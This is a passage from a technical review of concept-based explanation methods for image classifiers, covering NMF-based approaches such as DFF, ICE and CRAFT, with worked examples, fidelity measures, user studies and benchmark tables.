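because reordering the rows of a table doesn't change the sum of its squared entries. If someone shuffles the rows of A, the same concept vectors fit exactly as well as before, and the coefficients are the old ones in the new order. One could scramble the 980 positions, within and between photographs, factorise them, put the coefficients back in order, and end up with the same heatmaps. The row order matters only in step 3, when the coefficients go back to their places in the picture.

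So NMF doesn't favour concepts that form a connected region, and it can't learn that heads are usually above legs. The heatmaps still tend to be compact blobs, which must be due to the activations. Neighbouring positions usually show the same object, and their receptive fields overlap heavily. A position's vector can also encode its surroundings. With k = 3, Collins and colleagues found that two of the concepts in pictures of motorbikes corresponded to the top and the bottom of the wheels. NMF wasn't given coordinates, so the activation vectors at the top of a wheel must differ from those at the bottom.

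Later methods for finding parts added the missing information about layout. Hung, Jampani and colleagues (2019), in *SCOPS*, trained a network to divide an object into parts. Part of its training objective closely resembles NMF, in that non-negative amounts of a few non-negative vectors have to reproduce the activations at each position. Other terms penalise pixels that lie far from the centre of their part and require the parts to move with the image when it is shifted or rotated. On photographs of faces, the error in predicting the location of facial landmarks from the parts was 31.30 for DFF and 15.01 for SCOPS. SCOPS differs from DFF in several other ways, including a step that suppresses the background, so layout may account for only some of the gain.

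The same issue remains with transformer features. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) groups coherent regions of the image instead of separate patch tokens. On bird photographs, this raised agreement with annotated parts from 35.10 to 46.00 on the adjusted Rand index, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. On another dataset, one measure improved and a second got slightly worse.

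### Splitting objects into parts

Collins and colleagues first used iCoseg to test whether DFF's concepts correspond to parts that people recognise. iCoseg contains 38 sets of photographs, and each set shows the same subject on a single occasion. The team chose five sets of 5 to 41 images each and outlined the parts of the main object by hand, as well as some other things in the scene, such as camels near the pyramids.

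To score the heatmaps, they kept the pixels in the top quarter of each concept's values over the whole set. They labelled the concept with every annotated part that was more than half covered by these pixels. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the pixels and the labelled parts share, divided by the area that either covers. The table gives the labels and scores, in per cent, for two of the sets.

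| k | Gymnast | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole object 43 | whole object 57 |
| 2 | torso and waist 35; arms, legs and head 20 | pyramid 56; animal 36 |
| 3 | torso and waist 38; legs 33; arms and head 22 | pyramid 55; animal 36; background 27 |
| 4 | torso and waist 40; legs 37; torso, arms and head 33; background 14 | pyramid 52; animal 37; background 27; person 12 |

With k = 1, a single concept covers most of the gymnast's body. Setting k = 2 separates her limbs from her midsection, k = 3 separates her arms from her legs, and k = 4 adds a concept for the beam. The leg concept covers her legs in every photograph, although their pose changes. For the pyramids, a larger k mostly adds concepts for other things in the scene. Each row of the table comes from a separate factorisation, and NMF doesn't require the concepts for k = 3 to subdivide those for k = 2. Collins and colleagues therefore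 took the splitting as a sign that the activations form clusters within clusters. The splitting is not perfectly clean, since at k = 4 the gymnast's torso belongs to two concepts.

With k = 1, DFF can also be compared with methods that separate an object from its background. Collins and colleagues call the results comparable, which overstates how well DFF did. After a refinement step that makes the outlines follow edges in the image, DFF scored 76 on the elephants and 70 on the pyramids, where the best earlier methods scored 75 and 57. But it scored 51 on the Taj Mahal, 52 on the gymnast and 62 on the Statue of Liberty, where the best earlier methods scored 91, 94 and 94.

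They also found each concept's IoU with its single best-matching part, averaged these scores over concepts, and repeated this for different layers, networks, starting points and values of k. The best k was usually between 3 and 5, but this range reflects the annotations as well as the network. With more concepts, DFF began to separate ankles from thighs, and the score fell because the annotators had outlined only whole legs. Values of k above 5 can still be useful for finding finer concepts.

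Performance differed clearly between blocks of layers. The VGG networks all performed about equally well, but ResNet-101 did distinctly worse. Its lower resolution may be one reason, since the last grid of a ResNet has 7 by 7 positions for an image of the usual size, a quarter as many as VGG's. In their follow-up, Collins and Süsstrunk used DFF to draw boxes around buildings in two collections of photographs. This time they took an earlier layer of ResNet-50, a shallower relative of ResNet-101, with a grid as fine as VGG-16's. ResNet-50 did slightly better than VGG-16, with an IoU of 53.2% against 49.3% in one collection and 68.7% against 67.6% in the other. The network and the task were both different, so this doesn't settle whether resolution was the cause, but it suggests that ResNet activations aren't inherently unsuited to the method.

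The most demanding test used PASCAL-Parts, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined parts. For cows and horses, Collins and colleagues ran DFF with k = 3 and looked at the heatmaps of only five of the roughly 140 images to name the three concepts. They compared the results with those of a supervised model that had learned from annotated parts and had built-in assumptions about their size and symmetry. The scores are IoU in per cent.

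| Part | DFF | DFF with refinement | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, head | 40.53 | 45.20 | 41.55 |
| Cow, neck and torso | 59.48 | 58.87 | 60.98 |
| Cow, legs | 21.57 | 24.60 | 30.98 |
| Horse, head | 28.85 | 31.05 | 47.21 |
| Horse, neck and torso | 54.77 | 53.18 | 66.74 |
| Horse, legs | 28.94 | 28.81 | 38.18 |

On cows, DFF nearly matches the supervised model on every part except the legs, even though it needed a person to look at only five pictures. On horses, it is well behind on every part, and it's not clear why two such similar animals give such different results.

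A concept can score low even when it identifies a real part of an object. In pictures of aeroplanes, one concept consistently marked the wheels, but its IoU was only 1% or 2%. Collins and colleagues blame the coarse heatmaps. Their scoring rule also contributes, because it always keeps about a quarter of all pixels. If wheels fill 1% of the pictures, even a mask that covers them completely can't score above 1/25, or 4%.

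### Locating whole objects

Collins and colleagues also tested DFF on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They sorted the images into 20 sets, one per class, of 69 to 2,008 images each. They left out images whose only objects were cut off or marked as difficult. For each set they ran DFF with k = 1 and drew a box around the largest connected region in each heatmap. A box counted as correct if its IoU with an annotated box was above 50%.

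DFF located 42.87% of the objects without refinement and 43.51% with it, compared with 41.97% for the best earlier method. Results varied widely between classes. Without refinement, DFF located 79% of cats and 67% of dogs, but only 10% of bottles and 4% of chairs.

This result is weaker evidence for NMF than it may appear. With a single concept, the coefficient at a position is

u_p = (a_p · w) / (w · w)

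which is large wherever the activations are strong and resemble the most prominent pattern in the set. The best w is the strongest direction of the SVD, which has no negative entries for a non-negative table. An SVD that keeps one direction would therefore have produced the same heatmaps, and the test can't show any benefit from non-negativity. The tests with several concepts could have shown one, but Collins and colleagues didn't run PCA or k-means on the same activations for comparison. Nor does anything guarantee that the most prominent pattern is the object, and they mention that k = 1 can pick out the background.

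DFF is long out of date as a way of locating objects. *DADO* (2025), which uses features from a vision transformer, reaches 78.3% on the same collection. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the current protocol, which *Ensemble Foreground Management for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2025) also follows, uses all 5,011 images without sorting them by class and accepts a box around any annotated object as correct.

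### Whether the classifier uses the concepts

The tests on iCoseg and PASCAL-Parts give reasonable evidence that the directions NMF finds often correspond to parts people would outline. They also show that the activations of a network trained only on whole-image labels distinguish a cow's head from its legs. But every score compares heatmaps with human annotations, and none involves the network's output.

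A concept can be visible in the activations without affecting the decision. Take the wheel (2, 0, 1) and sky (0, 3, 1) concepts from the earlier example, in a network that ends with global average pooling and a linear layer. If the weights of some class are v = (1, 0, −2), then v · w is 0 for wheel and −2 for sky. The amount of wheel in the picture would not change the score of that class, even if a heatmap traced every wheel perfectly. Conversely, the network might depend on something that no annotator outlined, and a concept that captured it would get a low IoU.

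Olah and colleagues' estimates connect concepts to the output, but only through a linear approximation. A more direct approach is to replace the activations with their reconstruction, UW, and run the rest of the network. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, did this a few months after DFF, for a different purpose. They factorised batches of 50 images of one class and measured how accuracy fell as they lowered k. In the deeper layers, networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the correct ones. This measures how much the classifier depends on all the concepts together, but doesn't show which of them matter. Researchers first used such a substitution to test the concepts themselves in 2020.

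## 2020: testing concepts by putting the reconstruction back into the network

If a few concepts account for a network's decision, the network should make roughly the same decision when it receives only those concepts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) made this a routine test. Its method, ICE, factorises the activations for images of one class, rebuilds them from the concepts, and runs the rest of the network on the result. Any change in the output must come from information the concepts don't capture.

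ACE doesn't allow such a test, because it discards most of its image segments and has no good way to turn the remaining clusters back into activations. NMF concepts can be turned back into activations by multiplying U by W, which is why the method is called invertible.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) had used a similar test in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured how accurately a network could classify images from concept scores alone, and called this completeness. But they had no fixed way to convert the scores back into activations, so they trained a small network with 500 hidden units to do it. High accuracy may therefore be partly due to the extra network, which can learn complicated ways of guessing what the concepts left out. ICE trains nothing between the concepts and the classifier, so it is a stricter test.

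### From concepts back to a prediction

ICE usually works on the last grid of a convolutional network. It first runs what is essentially DFF on training images of one class and keeps W. For a new image, it finds the coefficients at each position with W held fixed, multiplies them by W, and passes the result to the remaining layers in place of the real activations.

To show a concept to a person, ICE averages the concept's coefficients over each image and displays the images with the highest averages. Within each image, it rescales the coefficients from 0 to 1 and highlights the areas where they exceed 0.5.

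Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways. Let F(x) be the network's output for image x, and F̂(x) its output when it runs on the reconstruction. The first measure is the share of predictions that stay the same:

(number of images where F and F̂ give the same label) / (number of images)

The second is the relative change in the class score:

Σ |F(x) − F̂(x)| / Σ |F(x)|

Here F(x) stands for the score of the image's true class, before the network converts its scores to probabilities, and the sums run over all test images. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

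The two measures can disagree. A class's score might fall by a third and still be the highest, in which case the first measure would show no change. Or the true class's score might barely move while another class overtakes it, in which case the second measure would show little change.

### Splitting a class score into concepts

Olah and colleagues' estimate of a neuron group's effect is exact at ResNet-50's last activation grid, because only averaging and a linear layer follow it. The estimate covers only the groups, whereas Zhang and colleagues also wrote down the remainder.

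Let r_p be the residual at position p, meaning the difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. Then

a_p = Σ_j u_pj w_j + r_p

The concept vectors are the same at every position, so averaging over positions affects only the coefficients and the residuals. With a bar for an average over positions,

ā = Σ_j ū_j w_j + r̄

It therefore makes no difference whether one rebuilds the activations at every position and averages them, or averages the coefficients first and multiplies by W once. With v for the weights of a class and b for its constant, or bias, the score is

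v · ā + b = Σ_j ū_j (w_j · v) + r̄ · v + b

Each concept adds to a class's score its average coefficient in the image times the weight w_j · v. This weight is the dot product of a concept vector and the classifier's weights for that class. Both are fixed after the factorisation, so the weight is the same for every image. If "wheel" has a weight of 3 for some class, raising its average coefficient by 1 adds 3 to that class's score in any image.

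This isn't true in earlier layers. Later ReLUs pass on a change only if their input is above zero, so the same extra amount of a concept can raise the score in one image and do nothing in another. For those layers, Zhang and colleagues average the derivative of the score over many images, which gives a single weight that may fit no particular image very well. They recommend the last grid partly for this reason. (Even there, the arbitrary scale of each concept vector carries over to its weight, so it is safer to compare contributions than weights.)

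When the network runs on the reconstruction, it computes everything in the last equation except r̄ · v. This term is exactly the difference between F and F̂, which is the part of the score that the explanation doesn't assign to any concept.

For an example, take wheel (2, 0, 1) and sky (0, 3, 1) again, in an image with only two positions.

| Position | Activations | Wheel | Sky | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
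| 1 | (1.4, 2.6, 3.2) | 1 | 1 | (−0.6, −0.4, 1.2) |
| 2 | (6.3, 0.2, 2.4) | 3 | 0 | (0.3, 0.2, −0.6) |
| Average | (3.85, 1.4, 2.8) | 2 | 0.5 | (−0.15, −0.1, 0.3) |

Suppose a class has v = (1, −1, 1) and a bias of 0.5. The weights are 3 for wheel and −2 for sky. Wheel contributes 6, sky −1, the residual 0.25 and the bias 0.5, for a score of 5.75. The reconstruction omits the residual, so its score is 5.5, a relative change of about 4%.

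A residual can also matter much more than this. The earlier sample with activations (4, 0, 0) had a wheel coefficient of 1.60 and a sky coefficient of zero. For a class with v = (1, 0, −2) and no bias, wheel has a weight of zero, so the concepts contribute nothing and the entire true score of 4 comes from the residual.

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) treat the leftover part as a concept of its own. Each of the other concepts can span several directions, and the extra concept contains all the remaining directions, so the concepts' contributions and the bias add up to exactly the class score. In a photograph of a police van, the extra concept covered mainly the background and was the only one that lowered the score. Multiplying each concept's part of the activations by v at every position gives a heatmap for that concept, and these heatmaps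 add up to the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved that a concept's contribution in ICE is the same however one measures it. One could add the concept to an empty reconstruction, remove it from the full one, or multiply its coefficients by the gradient. When the last step is linear, all three give ū_j (w_j · v). If either the remaining layers or the step from coefficients back to activations is nonlinear, the three can differ, and there may be no single correct value for a concept's contribution.

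### What averaging does to the residual

In the two-position example, the residual would add 1 to the score at the first position and subtract 0.5 at the second. After averaging, only 0.25 is left. A reconstruction can therefore be fairly poor at individual positions and still give nearly the right score.

Kůr and colleagues measured how much averaging over positions reduces the residual in a ResNet-50. In each of three runs, they drew 25,000 ImageNet photographs, fitted the concepts on half of them and calculated errors on the other half. They used PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of small neural network, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Averaging left about 38% of the residual. It would have left all of it if the residual were identical at all 49 positions, and a seventh (about 14%) if the residuals were independent and had no shared direction. The residuals therefore partly cancel but still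 have a good deal in common.

The linear layer reduces the effect further, because most of the averaged residual lies in directions that barely affect the scores. With these reductions combined, the scores changed by only about a tenth of the most that a residual of that size could have changed them. This fraction was nearly the same for PCA, NMF and k-means. These factorisations covered images of all classes at once, whereas ICE fits each class separately, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

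Averaging the coefficients can give a different result from fitting coefficients to the averaged activations. Suppose one position has activations (4, 0, 0) and another has (0, 3, 1). Their coefficients are (1.60, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.80, 0.50). Fitting the averaged activations, (2, 1.5, 0.5), gives (0.82, 0.42). The results differ because an unconstrained fit at the first position would have a slightly negative sky coefficient, which the non-negativity constraint sets to zero. In the average, the second position's sky outweighs that negative amount, so the constraint has no effect. If the constraint has no effect at any position, the two results are identical. This comparison assumes W is fixed, and a factorisation that learns W from averaged activations may find different concept vectors.

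### Measuring fidelity

Zhang and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other adapted to CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They fitted a separate factorisation for each class, with k from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and compared NMF with PCA and with k-means clustering of the same positions. When measuring the share of predictions that stayed the same, they considered only the top five classes as candidates, which makes a prediction less likely to change. The experiment took about 1,000 hours of computing.

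PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close, though the gap widened as k grew, and clustering was clearly the worst. This is the order one would expect from reconstruction error. PCA also had the advantage of subtracting the average activation vector first, which in effect gives it one more vector than NMF. Still, the ranking wasn't guaranteed, because none of the three methods uses the class scores when fitting the concepts.

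Fidelity improved with more concepts for all three methods. With 30 or more, using the reconstruction to classify images lowered accuracy by about 2 to 5% for NMF and PCA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a correct explanation is essential, users could accept this loss and replace the original model with the approximate one. The explanation would then describe the model in use perfectly, but it would have at least 30 concepts per class, which is a lot for a person to study.

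Agreement with the network can be much lower when k is small. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, reimplemented ICE for birds and tested it on distinguishing 4 to 14 species, using 5 to 30 concepts. On average, 88.9% of its predictions agreed with the network's. With five concepts, agreement dropped sharply, to 20% or less in the worst cases, and the drop was larger with more species. Above 15 concepts, agreement improved little.

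A trained mapping from the concepts back to the prediction, like the one in the completeness score, might recover more than multiplying by W does. Kůr and colleagues fitted new functions from the concept coefficients to the class scores, but for NMF the error fell by only about 3 to 6%. So when ICE gets a score wrong, the main reason is probably that the coefficients lack the necessary information. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) later took the network's predictions into account when choosing the concepts, by adding a penalty for changed predictions to the factorisation.

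### Asking people to recognise the concepts

To test whether people could understand the concepts, Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 participants through an online marketplace for small tasks. They assigned each participant to one of nine groups, one for each pairing of three network-dataset combinations with three ways of finding concepts. The third network was Inception-V3, another convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet.

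Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They had to choose the candidate that matched the highlighted area and then describe each candidate in a word or two. Each participant saw five practice images and 15 test images, each from a different class. The concepts came from factorisations with k = 10, and the candidates were the five with the highest weights. The researchers chose test images in which the concept was strongly present. The table gives the average percentage of correct matches, where guessing would give 20%.

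| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF beat PCA by a wide margin in all three settings (p < 0.001 for each). Its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that NMF concepts are easier to interpret than PCA's and at least as easy as those from clustering. They also say that clustering beats PCA, but for Inception-V3 the difference was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.754).

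PCA had the best fidelity but was the hardest for people to read. Greater readability doesn't always mean lower fidelity, since NMF did better than clustering on both. Compared with PCA, NMF had slightly lower fidelity but was much more readable, which seems like a good trade-off.

The study was small, with only about 17 people per group before the researchers excluded those who scored below 20%. The exclusions probably helped PCA most, because its scores were closest to guessing, so they are unlikely to explain its poor result. A bigger worry is that each group was tested on only 15 concepts, and a different draw might have changed the smaller differences. The comparison with clustering also isn't a direct test of ACE, which clusters image segments instead of positions.

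The other measures separated the methods much less. The researchers compared the descriptions by calculating how similar in meaning different people's words were. NMF and clustering both did significantly better than PCA on the bird photographs, but the methods did not differ significantly on ImageNet. People also didn't seem to notice when they were failing. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the PCA group reported an average confidence of 78.3% but got 37.8% of the matches right, and the NMF group was about equally confident. Kim and colleagues had found similar misplaced confidence with saliency maps, so asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them.

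### Why good fidelity doesn't make concepts readable

Fidelity depends only on the product UW, and many different sets of concepts can give the same product. In the four-row example from earlier, NMF and PCA both reconstruct the samples perfectly, so both would score perfectly on either fidelity measure in any network. However, they can explain the same class score differently. Sample 1 contains one unit of wheel and no sky, and its score for the class with v = (1, −1, 1) is 3, leaving out the bias. NMF attributes all of this to wheel, while PCA attributes about 1.5 to a blend of wheel and sky and about 1.5 to a contrast between them. Both explanations add up to the correct score, and no fidelity measure can show which of them a person would understand.

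Zhang and colleagues explain PCA's poor results in a similar way. After a ReLU, a concept can be present or absent but presumably not present in a negative amount, whereas PCA's directions start from the average activation vector and may point towards negative values. ICE probably makes this worse by showing only the images with the highest scores. If a direction contrasts wheel with sky, viewers would see wheels and not learn about the sky. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

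Vielhaben and colleagues found further signs of a problem with PCA, in a test that didn't involve people. Using a ResNet-50 and images from ten ImageNet classes, they removed the regions belonging to each concept in turn, starting with the most relevant, and filled the gaps with plausible surroundings. With the PCA version of ICE, accuracy fell after the first concept and then hardly changed, which suggests that PCA had put nearly everything relevant into one concept. A variant of their own method that forced the concepts to be at right angles to one another had the same problem, but the variants without this restriction didn't. NMF doesn't have the restriction either, but they didn't test the NMF version of ICE.

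People can also match a highlighted ear to other ears without understanding how the network reaches its decision. Mutahar and Miller came closer to testing that understanding. They showed 70 people explanations covering four bird species, with 15 concepts extracted for each explanation, and asked which species the network would choose for a new photograph. With ICE's concepts and weights, people were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With a decision tree that checks the same kind of concepts one at a time, they were right 74.7% of the time (p = 0.02). The tree agreed with the network on only 78.7% of images, about ten points fewer than ICE, so the less faithful explanation was again easier to use. The study had no group without an explanation, and both kinds of explanation included example photographs of the birds, so some participants may simply have picked the species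 that looked most like the new picture.

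## 2022: factorising pooled image crops

ICE gives every position of every image its own row of A. In 2022, Fel and colleagues proposed cutting the images into crops and giving each crop one row, containing its averaged activations. They called the method CRAFT, for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization. It followed disappointing results with heatmaps, which helped real users spot a network's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones, as Fel recounts in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). CRAFT is meant to identify what the network responds to as well as where.

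### From crops to concepts

Suppose a user wants to know what makes a ResNet-50 label photographs "chain saw".

1. Collect images that the network labels "chain saw", whether or not the label is correct.
2. Cut crops out of them and enlarge each crop to the network's input size.
3. Run each crop through the network separately, and average its grid of activation vectors into one row of A.
4. Factorise A with NMF. Fel and colleagues used k = 25 in all their experiments.
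5. Illustrate each concept with the crops that have the largest coefficients for it.

For a new image, which can be a whole photograph, CRAFT averages the activations in the same way, then finds the coefficients by non-negative least squares with W held fixed. In the chainsaw example, the six most important concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

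The first step matters because the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes. If Fel and colleagues had used only images that the network classified correctly, they would have left out the astronaut that it took for a shovel. Bhusal and colleagues, whose method FACE builds on CRAFT, do use only correctly classified images.

The number and size of the crops are up to the user. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) takes 16 evenly spaced crops of 64 by 64 pixels from each 224 by 224 image. A hundred images then give 1,600 rows, whereas factorising the positions of a ResNet-50's last grid would give 4,900. (For vision transformers, the same paper takes each crop's class token instead of an average.)

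### What averaging does to the factorisation

Averaging can make it impossible to tell which concepts are correct. For example, the concepts could again be wheel (2, 0, 1) and sky (0, 3, 1), with two images built from the samples in the four-row example. The first image consists of samples 4 and 2, and the second of samples 3 and 2.

| Image | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average | Average coefficients |
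|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 1) | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 1.5) | (0.5, 1) |

If NMF factorises the four positions with k = 2, the only exact solution is wheel and sky, because one position in the first image contains only wheel and another contains only sky. After averaging, both rows mix wheel and sky. The wheel and sky vectors still reproduce both rows exactly, but so do the two rows themselves when used as concept vectors.

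The two solutions lead to different explanations of the same score. For a class with weights v = (1, −1, 1) and no bias, the first image scores 2. With the true concepts, wheel adds 3 and sky subtracts 1. A single concept accounts for the whole score when the mixed concepts are used, so a user wouldn't learn that the sky had counted against the class.

Crops help because some are likely to contain only one concept. Suppose one crop of the first image covers just the wheel and another just the sky, with the same activations as the two positions. A then gains the rows (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). These are pure samples, so wheel and sky are again the only exact solution.

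How well this works depends on what is in the pictures. A 64-pixel crop covers about 8% of the image and still averages 49 positions. Sky and grass often fill such a crop, but a dog's eye rarely does, so its activations get averaged with those of the surrounding fur, and the factorisation may never receive a sample of one without the other. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection, arguing that averaging before factorising treats concepts as if they were spread evenly over the image and loses structure at the level of parts. The objection is strongest when each row is the average of a whole image, and weakens as the crops get smaller.

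*Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) factorises before pooling, for a similar reason. It uses NMF to group the positions of each aerial image by their channel responses, then combines them with one weight per group so that all parts of an object count equally.

### What crops cost

Cropping removes context that the classifier may rely on. A plain blue crop could show sky, sea or a painted wall, and the network has to process it without the surroundings that would distinguish them. CRAFT can therefore learn concept vectors from activations that would never occur at that location in the full image.

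Enlarging the inputs may also cause problems, because a 64-pixel crop becomes 3.5 times as wide and rather blurry. Fel and colleagues expect this to do little harm because modern networks train on crops, and *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses the same argument. The argument is reasonable, but the usual training recipe draws crops that cover between 8% and 100% of an image, which puts 64-pixel crops at the very bottom of that range. The argument doesn't apply to networks trained without such cropping.

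Smaller crops are purer but have less context and need more enlargement. Bhusal and colleagues found that crops of more than 60 pixels did better on all their measures, but larger crops also made the concepts coarser, so they chose 64 pixels as a compromise. *NeurFlow* (2025), which studies groups of neurons, uses crops at the full, half and quarter size of the image. Neurons in early layers responded mostly to the small crops and those in later layers to the large ones, so the best size probably depends on the layer.

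### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

Fel and colleagues give another reason for preferring crops, which is that ICE, they write, works "at the level of convolutional kernels" and therefore finds localised concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. Bhusal and colleagues repeat this claim. It describes the algorithm incorrectly, and neither paper reports an experiment on it.

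ICE gives each position in an image's activation grid its own row in the matrix, as Collins and colleagues did before, so the factorisation ignores where in the image a position lies. If the activation vectors for grass are the same at the top and bottom of an image, their coefficients will be the same too. If one vector is a scaled-up copy of the other, its coefficient will be larger, but the concept won't change. TCAV instead flattens the whole grid into one row, which gives each channel a separate column for every position. If ICE did this, grass in two places would involve different columns.

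ICE could still separate the two kinds of grass if the network gives them different activations. Grass below a horizon has different surroundings from grass under a cow's feet, and the zeros that convolutional layers add around the edge of an image can also reveal location. Something like this must have happened when Collins and colleagues found separate concepts for the tops and bottoms of motorbike wheels. Crops would remove many of these differences, which would help a user who wants a single "grass" concept but would hide any difference in how the classifier treats the two kinds.

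### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

The first of CRAFT's three additions to plain NMF splits concepts that people can't interpret into sub-concepts. In the last layers of a classifier, the activations for images of the same class become increasingly similar, because the final linear layer has to separate the classes. Fel and colleagues suspect that this merges concepts that earlier layers keep separate. For a concept that is hard to interpret, CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those. The new concept vectors are the sub-concepts, and the user can repeat the procedure on any of them.

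The 10% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. If only 2% of the crops show the concept, most of the selected crops will show something else. The second factorisation also describes everything in the selected crops, including things that tend to appear next to the concept, so a "sub-concept" of a parachute canopy might be the sky behind it.

### Importance by total Sobol indices

The second addition is a new estimate of concept importance. ACE ranks its concepts by TCAV scores, which measure how often a tiny step along a concept vector raises the class score. Fel and colleagues object that derivatives in large networks are noisy, increasingly so in layers further from the output. TCAV scores also fail at the last grid of a ResNet, where the derivative is w_j · v for every image. A concept's score there can only be 0 or 1, which is useless for ranking.

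CRAFT instead borrows a measure from sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input of a model affects its output. It multiplies the coefficients of each concept j by a random number m_j between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the concept and 1 leaves it unchanged. It then rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network to get an output Y, and repeats this with many sets of random numbers. The total Sobol index of concept j is

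S_j = E[ Var(Y | every m except m_j) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the output when only m_j varies and the multipliers of all the other concepts are held fixed, averaged over many settings of those other multipliers. Dividing it by the total variance of the output gives the share of the variance that involves concept j.

If only averaging and a linear layer follow, the index has a simple form. Let c_j = ū_j (w_j · v) be the contribution of concept j to the class score, as in ICE. The output is then Σ_j m_j c_j plus a constant. The multipliers are independent and have equal variances, which cancel, leaving

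S_j = c_j² / Σ_i c_i²

In the two-position image used to explain ICE, wheel contributed 6 to the score and sky −1. Their Sobol indices are 36/37 (0.97) and 1/37 (0.03). Squaring removes the sign, so the index doesn't show that sky lowered the score. It also makes wheel look 36 times as important as sky, although its contribution was only six times as large in magnitude. At the last grid, ICE's contributions are therefore more informative, and they don't require random sampling.

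Sobol indices are more useful at earlier layers, where concepts can interact. If the output is m_1 × m_2, for example, the network needs both concepts to recognise the class, and each has a total index of 4/7. These add up to more than 1 because the total index counts an interaction towards every concept involved.

Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on 100,000 ImageNet photographs with a revised version of ResNet-50, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. They removed concepts from the reconstruction, or added them, in order of importance and tracked the class score. The score fell faster on removal and rose faster on addition with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking, including when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorisations. They didn't include ICE's contributions in the comparison, which would have been a harder test.

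### Heatmaps through the factorisation

CRAFT's third addition is a way to locate a concept within an image. ICE can do this by reshaping a column of U into a heatmap, but CRAFT's averaging leaves only one coefficient per concept for a whole crop or image. CRAFT therefore calculates how much that coefficient would change if each part of the image changed slightly.

Ordinary back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, covers the path from the pixels to the activations. The path from the activations to the coefficients is harder, because a non-negative least squares solver reaches its answer through many small improvements, and differentiating every one of them would be slow. Implicit differentiation needs only the final answer. At the solution, each coefficient is either zero or at its best value. This must remain true after a tiny change in the activations,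 which determines how the coefficients have to move. Leaving aside borderline cases, coefficients at zero stay there. The others behave as in ordinary least squares, so with W₊ for the concept vectors whose coefficients are positive, their derivatives are the columns of

W₊ᵀ (W₊ W₊ᵀ)⁻¹

The sample (4, 0, 0) had a positive coefficient only for wheel. The derivatives of that coefficient with respect to the three channels are (0.4, 0, 0.2), and those of the sky coefficient are all zero. In sample 3, (2, 3, 2), both concepts are present, and the derivatives for wheel become (0.41, −0.06, 0.18). The middle value is negative because raising channel 2 increases the sky coefficient, so sky accounts for more of channel 3 and leaves less for wheel.

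Fel and colleagues' version is more general and can also differentiate W. It requires extra variables that measure how strongly the non-negativity constraint holds each entry at zero. The popular solver in the scikit-learn library doesn't return these, so they wrote their own solver and initialised it with scikit-learn's solution.

Any gradient-based heatmap method can then use a concept's coefficient in place of a class score. Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which extends class activation maps to other architectures using gradients. Methods that cover part of the image and measure the effect don't need derivatives, since one can solve for the coefficients again for each covered image.

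At the last grid, as long as the same concepts stay positive, a coefficient is the average over positions of a_p · g, where a_p is the activation vector at position p and g holds the coefficient's derivatives. In the first image from the pooling example, both concepts are present, so g for wheel is (0.41, −0.06, 0.18). The product a_p · g is then 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, exactly the amounts of wheel that were averaged to give 1. So the location isn't really lost, provided that W contains the right concepts. One could also skip the derivatives and fit coefficients at every position with W held fixed, which is how Bhusal and colleagues represent images when they test which concepts matter.

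### Crops compared with positions

Akash and colleagues compared ICE and CRAFT on three image collections: 500 classes of ImageNet, 364 kinds of scene from Places365, and retinal photographs covering four eye diseases. They used three measures, and higher is better for each. Agreement is the share of images that keep the same label after reconstruction. Deletion is roughly the average loss of accuracy as concepts are removed in order of importance. Insertion is how quickly accuracy recovers as concepts are added to an empty reconstruction.

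| Images | Method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | ICE | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |
| Places365 | CRAFT | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
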